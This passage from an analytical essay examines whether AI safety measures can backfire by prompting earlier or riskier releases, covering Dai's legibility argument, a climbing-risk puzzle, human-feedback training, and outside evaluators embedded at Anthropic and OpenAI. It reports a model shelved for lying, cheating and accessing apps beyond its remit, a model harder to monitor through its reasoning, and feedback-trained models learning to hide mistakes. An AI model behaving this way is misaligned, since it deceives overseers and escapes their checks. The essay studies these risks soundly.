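The halt assumption held in this case because the company's leaders recognised a problem and gave up a launch they might otherwise have announced at a developer conference the next day.

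The delay was short, though. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, which was 50 days after OpenAI confirmed the decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited only 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a new top model. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by waiting. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and it still released two cheaper GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra, which Keverenge (2026) mentions in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*.

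The length of such a delay limits how much harm Dai's mechanism can do. If a company will hold a model back for at most seven weeks, solving the problem early can't bring the release forward by more than that. The exposed period in the example would grow from four years to a little over four, instead of six. Short delays could still add up if each one pushed back every later model. Ten delays of seven weeks would come to about 16 months.

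Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI was expected to turn to improving the safety of future models. If that work made GPT-6.2 Astra fit to release, then solving the legible problem ended the delay, as Dai describes. The work presumably also gave customers a more honest model than they would have had in October if OpenAI had ignored its tests.

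OpenAI's other decisions that summer were mixed. It paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. It also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cybersecurity risk. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company responded by isolating its test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and monitoring it more widely.

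OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in early September, although it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, describes this as an uncomfortable tradeoff, because OpenAI also said the model was better aligned than earlier ones. Researchers had recognised the monitoring problem and OpenAI had published it, but the company still released the model. The halt assumption therefore held for one legible problem and failed for another at the same company within a single month.

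These examples may be a poor guide to the systems Dai has in mind. Leaders might wait much longer if they thought a model could kill millions of people, or they might feel they had to go ahead because a rival was about to build the same thing. The decision in September was also OpenAI's alone. Jackson (2026) argued in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company deserved credit for its decision but that a private company should not be making it.

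Leaders probably release a system once the risk seems low enough to them, rather than waiting for a complete solution, and they may give their own losses more weight than everyone else's. Suppose a company will accept a 5 percent chance of disaster, while the public would accept only 1 percent. Safety work that cuts the risk from 8 to 4 percent leads the company to release a system the public would reject, exposing people to a 4 percent risk they didn't face before. Further work that cuts the risk to 2 percent makes them safer. Safety research can therefore do harm by prompting a release, even though the same kind of research helps once the system is in use.

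### "Good things are good"

The alignment researcher John Wentworth was suspicious of the form of Dai's argument, which asks people to forgo an improvement because others will respond badly to it. He said the usual reply is that "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to keep the improvement and deal with the bad response directly. He said he didn't necessarily endorse either reply.

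Dai answered that the case against making AI more capable has the same form. A more capable model harms nobody until someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. People who build such models can also say that good things are good, since nearly everyone ultimately wants AI to be both safe and capable. And they can trust others to make it safe. Wentworth replied that capabilities research is different because it directly builds something dangerous, whatever other people decide. Dai responded that some capabilities research is only theoretical, and that even a finished model does damage only if people handle it badly.

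Dai's answer is a good reply to anyone who rejects his argument just because it depends on a bad response. Most AI safety researchers worry about how companies will use more capable models, so they can't consistently ignore how companies will use safety methods. But Dai doesn't address the size of the response in his answer, and, as Smeed said of better roads, a bad response need not cancel the whole benefit.

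One of Dai's readers wrote that the post had made him care slightly less about preventing the use of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That conclusion is reasonable only if companies would hold their models back without safeguards against such use. If they would release the models anyway, less work on safeguards means that more people can get help building a weapon.

### The climbing argument

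Dai is concerned with the time left to solve other problems. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, reach a more sweeping conclusion by considering how powerful AI will be when it finally fails. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so a friend who wants to spare her a worse injury should refuse.

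The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur at some point. (The philosophers suggest counting any event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at the first failure, the worse the world is expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

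The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to safety in general. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels, but a safer AI system may stay in use while its developers make it more powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One is the optimistic reply that failure is not certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt this for three reasons. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, such as the regulator who writes a rule or the switch that cuts the power. Second, each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last, like hitting a shrinking bullseye, while causing damage takes no precision. Third, if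 AI systems help protect people from other AI systems, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster.

People who favour mitigation accept that failures will happen but want to make them less harmful, as a net would for the climber. They deny that a more powerful system's failure must be worse. Cappelen and colleagues reply that cleaning up after a disaster is usually harder than causing it, and that no one can bring back the dead. They concede that ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs, can be worthwhile, and that fixing handles to the rock might be a very good idea, because the climber could use them both to avoid falling and to slow a fall.

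The third group, whom the philosophers call holists, think it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. People might learn more from a serious accident than from a minor one, or AI might do enough good beforehand to outweigh the damage. In the strongest version of this argument, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total will fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so they should still save it.

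Cappelen and colleagues classify holism as an attack on the third premise, but the terrorist example refutes the second, which treats the size of the first disaster as a guide to the overall outcome. The example is consistent with the third premise, since saving the village does make the first attack bigger. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is true only if the first failure stops the climb or at least makes later falls less severe. A climber who breaks an ankle at four feet goes home, but if she started climbing again, refusing her the chalk would have saved her from very little.

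Whether safety measures raise or lower expected harm can depend on whether development continues after a failure. Suppose that an AI failure in the first year would do one unit of harm, that the harm from a failure grows by 20 percent a year, and that safety measures cut the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 25 percent. The measures double the expected harm from the first failure, from 1.25 to 2.5 units, which is consistent with the climbing argument. But if development continues after each failure, they halve the expected total harm over ten years, from about 13 units to 6.5.

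Whether it is worth preventing an early and fairly small disaster then depends on how people would respond to it. If they would ban dangerous systems or slow down for decades, preventing it could be a mistake. Cappelen and colleagues rely on something like this in their reply to the terrorist example, where they suggest that losing the village might lead to better protection for the town. Elsewhere they doubt that people and organisations could learn from accidents quickly enough, and it is hard to hold both views with much confidence.

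The first premise matters too, because it rules out preventing failure altogether, which is the main purpose of safety measures. Suppose a failure now would do 4 units of harm and a later one 10. If safety work only postpones the failure, it makes things worse. If it also gives AI a 70 percent chance of never failing, the expected harm is 3 units and the work is worth doing. The break-even point is a 60 percent chance. Optimists can therefore reject the conclusion without assuming perfect safety, although they would need a higher chance of success if the later failure were much more destructive.

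One part of the climbing argument is similar to Dai's. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will bring dangerous systems sooner.

### Training on human feedback

Researchers have already had this dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the original model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Safety researchers helped to develop the method as an early step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which became a huge commercial success after its release in late 2022.

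Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, defended the work in 2023, arguing that researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems without first putting basic solutions into practice. In Dai's terms, solving a less legible problem, such as how to align AI systems whose work people can't check, may depend on first solving a more legible one, such as how to align current models. This is the case in the table above where extra work on the legible problem also brings forward the solution to the hidden one. The extra work is worthwhile if it brings that solution forward by more than two years.

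Christiano also thought that the method had done little to speed up AI. He argued that companies could get much of the benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and that they would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable to them. Holding it back might have led people to underestimate what models could do, making progress come later but more suddenly. He accepted that human feedback made models more useful, which gave companies some reason to go faster, and he wanted researchers to judge new work by whether it dealt with a real alignment problem.

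His critics replied that ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment in AI, and that human feedback had done much to make it pleasant and reliable enough for the public. Wentworth's objection, in a comment on Dai's post, is less about lost time than about legible progress that makes hidden problems worse, and human feedback is his main example. For example, people reward answers that look right to them, so a model may learn to hide mistakes they would otherwise notice. Dai thinks it reasonable to worry about both. He would also question how far the harder problems depend on the easier ones, and would ask Christiano whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

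It is hard to say who was right, because nobody can observe an AI industry that never used human feedback, whereas the Munich taxi trial had a comparison group. ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than earlier chatbots and a simple interface that anyone could try for free. To separate the effect of human feedback from these influences, researchers would have to know how popular a version trained only by imitation would have been, and how investors would have reacted to it.

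They would also need to know when another company would have found the method. If a rival would have released a similar product six months later, the safety researchers brought the boom forward by six months at most. If nobody else would have tried it for three years, the harm could be much larger, but so could the benefit, because later alignment research that builds on the method would also have started three years later.

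## Predicting the response and designing for it

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, nobody had measured how investors would react to a chatbot trained on human feedback, and it isn't clear that anyone could have. The direction of a reaction is usually easier to guess than its size. It was easy to guess that age checks would send some people to VPNs, but nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that American adults would cancel 80 percent of the blocks' effect, or that seat belts would hardly change how people drive.

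### Why people fail to foresee a reaction

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people don't foresee the results of what they do:

1. They lack the knowledge, and often have to act before they can get it.
2. They make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
3. They want the intended result so badly that they don't consider any others.
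4. Their values require the action, so they don't ask what will follow from it. Merton's example was the Protestant belief in hard work and thrift, which made people rich and so undermined their austere way of life.
5. Somebody publishes a prediction and people act on it. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and in Merton's view this helped persuade them to organise, which slowed the process down.

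Errors in prediction that come from bad habits or wishful thinking are the easiest to correct, because someone with no stake in the project can ask who will react and why. India's planners could have asked more village women whether they wanted an IUD. Errors that come from missing knowledge are harder to correct and usually require a trial. Planners can use Sarewitz and Nelson's rules to recognize that a fix depends heavily on people, but not to predict what those people will do.

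David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that waiting for better knowledge makes a technology harder to change. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what is wrong with it. By the time its harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He advised preferring decisions that people can reverse cheaply if they turn out badly.

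A company can follow this advice with software by giving a new feature to 5 percent of its users, and it can withdraw the feature the same day. But it can't undo what its rivals have learned from the release. If OpenAI had taken ChatGPT offline after two months, other companies would still have known that the public wanted chatbots.

### What a claim of backfire needs

People who expect a bad reaction can be wrong too. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman looked at two centuries of arguments against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. He found opponents repeatedly making three claims, which he called futility (the reform would achieve nothing), perversity (it would produce the opposite of what its supporters wanted) and jeopardy (it would endanger something people had already won). He accepted that reforms sometimes have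 these results, but warned that anyone can make these claims against any reform. He also noticed that futility and perversity are hard to reconcile, since the first assumes that society hardly changes and the second that it changes a great deal in the wrong direction.

Futility corresponds to an offset of about 1, and perversity to an offset above 1. Someone who claims either needs a comparison with people who didn't get the fix and an estimate of the direct effect that doesn't come from the disappointing result. They should also be able to point to the reaction, such as more deaths among pedestrians or more people using VPNs.

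Trials also need enough data. Suppose a device should prevent 20 injuries, and a trial finds that it prevented 4, give or take 10. The best estimate of the offset is 0.8, but the true figure could be between 0.3 and 1.3, so the device could be fairly useful or harmful. Similarly, the margin of error in the Washington body camera trial was too wide to establish that cameras are futile.

Dai's argument about legible problems doesn't meet this standard yet, so although it is a good reason to look for the reaction Dai predicts, it is a weak reason to stop working on a safety problem.

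### Making the safe choice cheap

Designers can plan for people's reactions by giving them little reason to react badly. Weinberg's clean electric car works without anyone's goodwill if it is also the cheapest car. Paul Christiano applied the same idea to AI in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital. He calls a system *efficient* if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any system people could build with the available technology. He calls it *safe* if it does what its users would want, and in particular if they keep control of most of the money or influence it acquires.

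If developers can build safe AI systems that are as efficient as unsafe ones, Christiano thinks the most serious danger is over, however badly companies and governments coordinate. If safe systems are less efficient, somebody has to stop people from using the unsafe ones, and this gets harder as the gap grows. He thought society had a good chance of handling a 10 percent gap but was "pretty unlikely" to handle a tenfold one. Many engineers would rather work on something they think is good for people, which gives safe projects a small advantage, and light regulation could add to it. But he would be surprised if governments managed to keep out systems many times more efficient than the safe ones, given how hard they have found nuclear disarmament.

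A large gap also compounds, because people reinvest what they earn. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. The lower figure compares them with average economic growth and the higher one with returns on other capital. He doesn't give the calculation, but a simple one comes close. If ordinary investments grow by 4 percent a year and unsafe ones by 40 percent, compounding continuously, the unsafe ones gain over ten years by a factor of

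e^(10 × (0.40 − 0.04)) = e^3.6 ≈ 37

With rates of 7.5 and 75 percent, the factor is about 850. If unsafe systems start with a thousandth of all investment, after ten years they have about 4 percent of it at the lower rates and 46 percent at the higher ones. If their advantage is 10 percent instead of tenfold, their relative gain over a decade is only 4 to 8 percent, which leaves plenty of time to respond.

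Christiano therefore thinks raising safe systems from 10 to 90 percent of full efficiency is more valuable than raising them from 1 to 10 percent, and he doesn't think researchers need to reach 100. He makes an exception for a developer so far ahead that nobody could catch up, which could accept a safe system that took ten weeks to do what an unsafe one could do in one. But he doubts that any developer will have such a lead.

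The 10 percent and tenfold figures are his judgement, and nobody has tested them. His argument also covers only the possibility that people will choose unsafe systems because they are cheaper. Even with a cheap safety method, a developer could still trade the added safety for a more powerful system, as the tradeoff model predicts.

### When developers don't look for the best bargain

Less burdensome safety methods help most if developers choose methods by weighing the safety they provide against the burden they impose. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems nobody can fully trust, describes two situations in which developers do this in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In one, the developer shares the safety researcher's beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a rival it considers dangerous is a year behind. In the other, the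 developer cares less about safety but accepts a limited burden to satisfy safety-minded employees, and lets them choose the measures. In both situations, a method that provides more safety for the same burden is likely to be popular.

This fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or badly informed staff. The company then has a reason to do whatever satisfies them with the least disruption to its work. Suppose one measure cuts the risk of disaster by four percentage points and slows the company down by 2 percent. Another cuts the risk by one point and slows the company down by 1 percent, but is much easier to explain on television. A developer that wants to be safe would choose the first, while one that mainly wants its critics to stop would choose the second. If a researcher then halved the slowdown caused by the first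 measure, the company trying to quiet its critics might not notice.

Redwood suggests that researchers favour techniques that still work when a company is half-hearted about them, preferably ones that outsiders can check. It also suggests that people who campaign for safety consider how hard it would be to get a company to adopt each measure, which depends partly on its cost but also on who likes it and whether anyone can verify it. Redwood doubts that a legal limit on the risk of an AI takeover would restore the simple bargain, because it expects companies' official risk estimates to be wrong.

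This seems a fair correction to Christiano's approach. A safety method that costs almost nothing is still valuable, because even an insincere company has little reason to refuse it. But a method that costs 10 percent may need somebody who understands it well enough to insist on it.

### Studying the setting as well as the model

The setting in which a safety technique has to work includes a company that wants its critics to stop, but engineers usually ignore that setting. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five ways that people trying to make algorithms fair make this mistake, and calls them traps. The designers of a hypothetical score that predicts which defendants will miss a court hearing could fall into all five.

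| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out people who act on the result | Designers test the score's accuracy but not what judges do with it |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a place it doesn't fit | A rural county uses a score built from the records of a city with good buses |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole of a social idea | The score has equal error rates for every group, but defendants can't dispute it |
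| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the place that adopts it | Judges come to see risk as the main question and pay less attention to everything else |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer is a technology | Many defendants miss hearings because they have no childcare |

The ripple effect is the closest match to the social response because it covers everything people change once they have the tool. Critch asks safety researchers to work out who will use their results and how, which is one way to avoid the framing trap.

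Most tests of AI evaluate only the model. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed adding two layers of evaluation, one for how people interact with a system and one for its effects on society as its use spreads. Testing the mammogram software by itself would measure how often its suggestions were right, but not how often radiologists follow the wrong ones.

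Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on an AI company's procedures as on the model. For example, a company's monitoring may not cover every place where its staff run a model, or staff may not respond properly to what it finds. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo says such tests could not have caught the recent security incident involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

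Engineers can object that studying the whole setting is slow and hard to make precise. The stove trial in Orissa took four years, while OpenAI released a replacement for its shelved model in 50 days. An engineer can calculate an equal error rate, but "the whole setting" has no obvious boundary. For example, it is unclear whether a study of the court score should include the defendant's employer or the bus company.

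This objection is right about any attempt to study everything, but it is weaker against a study of one reaction by one group of people. Anthropic's test with planted commands took only one session per tester, and it gave engineers a number that testing the model alone could not have provided. A short study misses slow reactions, such as reviewers losing their skills over a year, so somebody has to repeat the measurement after release.

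### Outside observers at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can still ignore a good study, so some fixes include measures that make them harder to ignore. American states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, and Seva Mandir linked its teachers' pay to their attendance photographs. In autumn 2026, two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can examine this evidence and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic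 can't veto their findings. But the company can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Williams and Freund had worried that a company might avoid admitting such a finding, so it helps to have an outside reviewer who can report it.

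A second report from the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed the limits of the arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still can't check the conclusions.

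Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers work faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

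Anthropic's reason isn't necessarily cynical, since information that speeds up its rivals could make everyone less safe. But that is a better reason to withhold the evidence from the public than from a committee that offers to keep it confidential.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the inside of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

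Apollo and Transluce have published much of what they agreed to. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), further terms that Mowshowitz quotes, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | Do models try to subvert their developers' controls, and would anyone notice? | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour? |
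| OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| The evaluator may not publish | What employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| The evaluator may disclose | How the limits affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

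In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

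Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but also say clearly that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. An evaluator who can publish a list of refused requests gives the company a little more reason to grant them.

People inside the company can adapt to observers too. Employees could discuss awkward results in messages that evaluators can't read. Evaluators who hope to be invited back could become less critical. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but it expects a larger assessment in early 2027. Nobody has reported either reaction so far. Redwood points to a subtler reaction, in which evaluators have to concentrate on whatever they can justify to their audience and the company then improves those things first.

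Under the published terms, the evaluators can inform people but cannot stop a release. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on decisions, as happened with the time-clock records in Udaipur. Transluce has partly guarded against this, because its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take complaints there directly. It is still unknown whether the committee would delay a profitable model in response.

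### Four questions for a safety feature

Before releasing a safety feature, a developer can ask who will respond to it, what they would gain, how large an offset would defeat the feature's purpose, and what trial would detect one that large.

Suppose a firm's employees use an AI agent to write and send emails, and the agent tries to send confidential information to the wrong person 200 times a year. The supplier adds a filter that stops 60 percent of these attempts. If nobody changed their behaviour, the filter would prevent 120 leaks a year.

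Several people can gain by changing their behavior in response. Employees save time if they check the agent's emails less carefully or let it write more of them. Managers can give it sensitive files that only people used to handle. Someone whose harmless emails are repeatedly stopped by the filter can switch to a personal account. The supplier can sell the agent to hospitals that used to think it too risky, though a trial at one firm would never detect those sales.

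Suppose the filter is worth its cost and inconvenience only if it prevents at least 30 leaks a year. The largest acceptable offset is then 1 − 30/120, or 0.75. The table shows how employees' behavior could push the offset above that limit.

| Response | Attempted leaks | Leaks that get through | Leaks prevented | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| 50 percent more emails | 300 | 120 | 80 | 0.33 |
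| 50 percent more leaks per email | 300 | 120 | 80 | 0.33 |
| Both | 450 | 180 | 20 | 0.83 |

The filter is still worthwhile if only one of the responses occurs, but not if both do. The firm should also count leaks per email, because the extra emails may be useful. Even with both responses, each email is 40 percent less likely to leak something than before the filter.

To find out how employees respond, the firm could randomly give half its teams the working filter. On the other teams, the filter would run unseen and only record what it would have stopped. Those records would give the direct effect, and comparing actual leaks in the two halves would give the actual benefit. The firm should assign whole teams rather than individuals because coworkers influence one another, and that influence may have blurred the results of the body camera trial. To catch leaks through personal accounts, it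 could also plant fake client records that send an alert when someone opens them elsewhere. The trial should last more than a year, since the stoves in Orissa reduced smoke for only about a year.

One firm would probably be too small to tell an offset of 0.33 from one of 0.83. With about 100 attempted leaks in the half without the filter, chance alone would make the estimated offset uncertain by about 0.45 in either direction. Ten similar firms would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.15.

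The firms should also decide in advance what they will do if the offset is too large, and give the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from the extra emails. They might keep the filter but limit how many emails the agent can send. If the limit kept the number of emails at its old level but employees were still careless, the offset would be 0.33 instead of 0.83.
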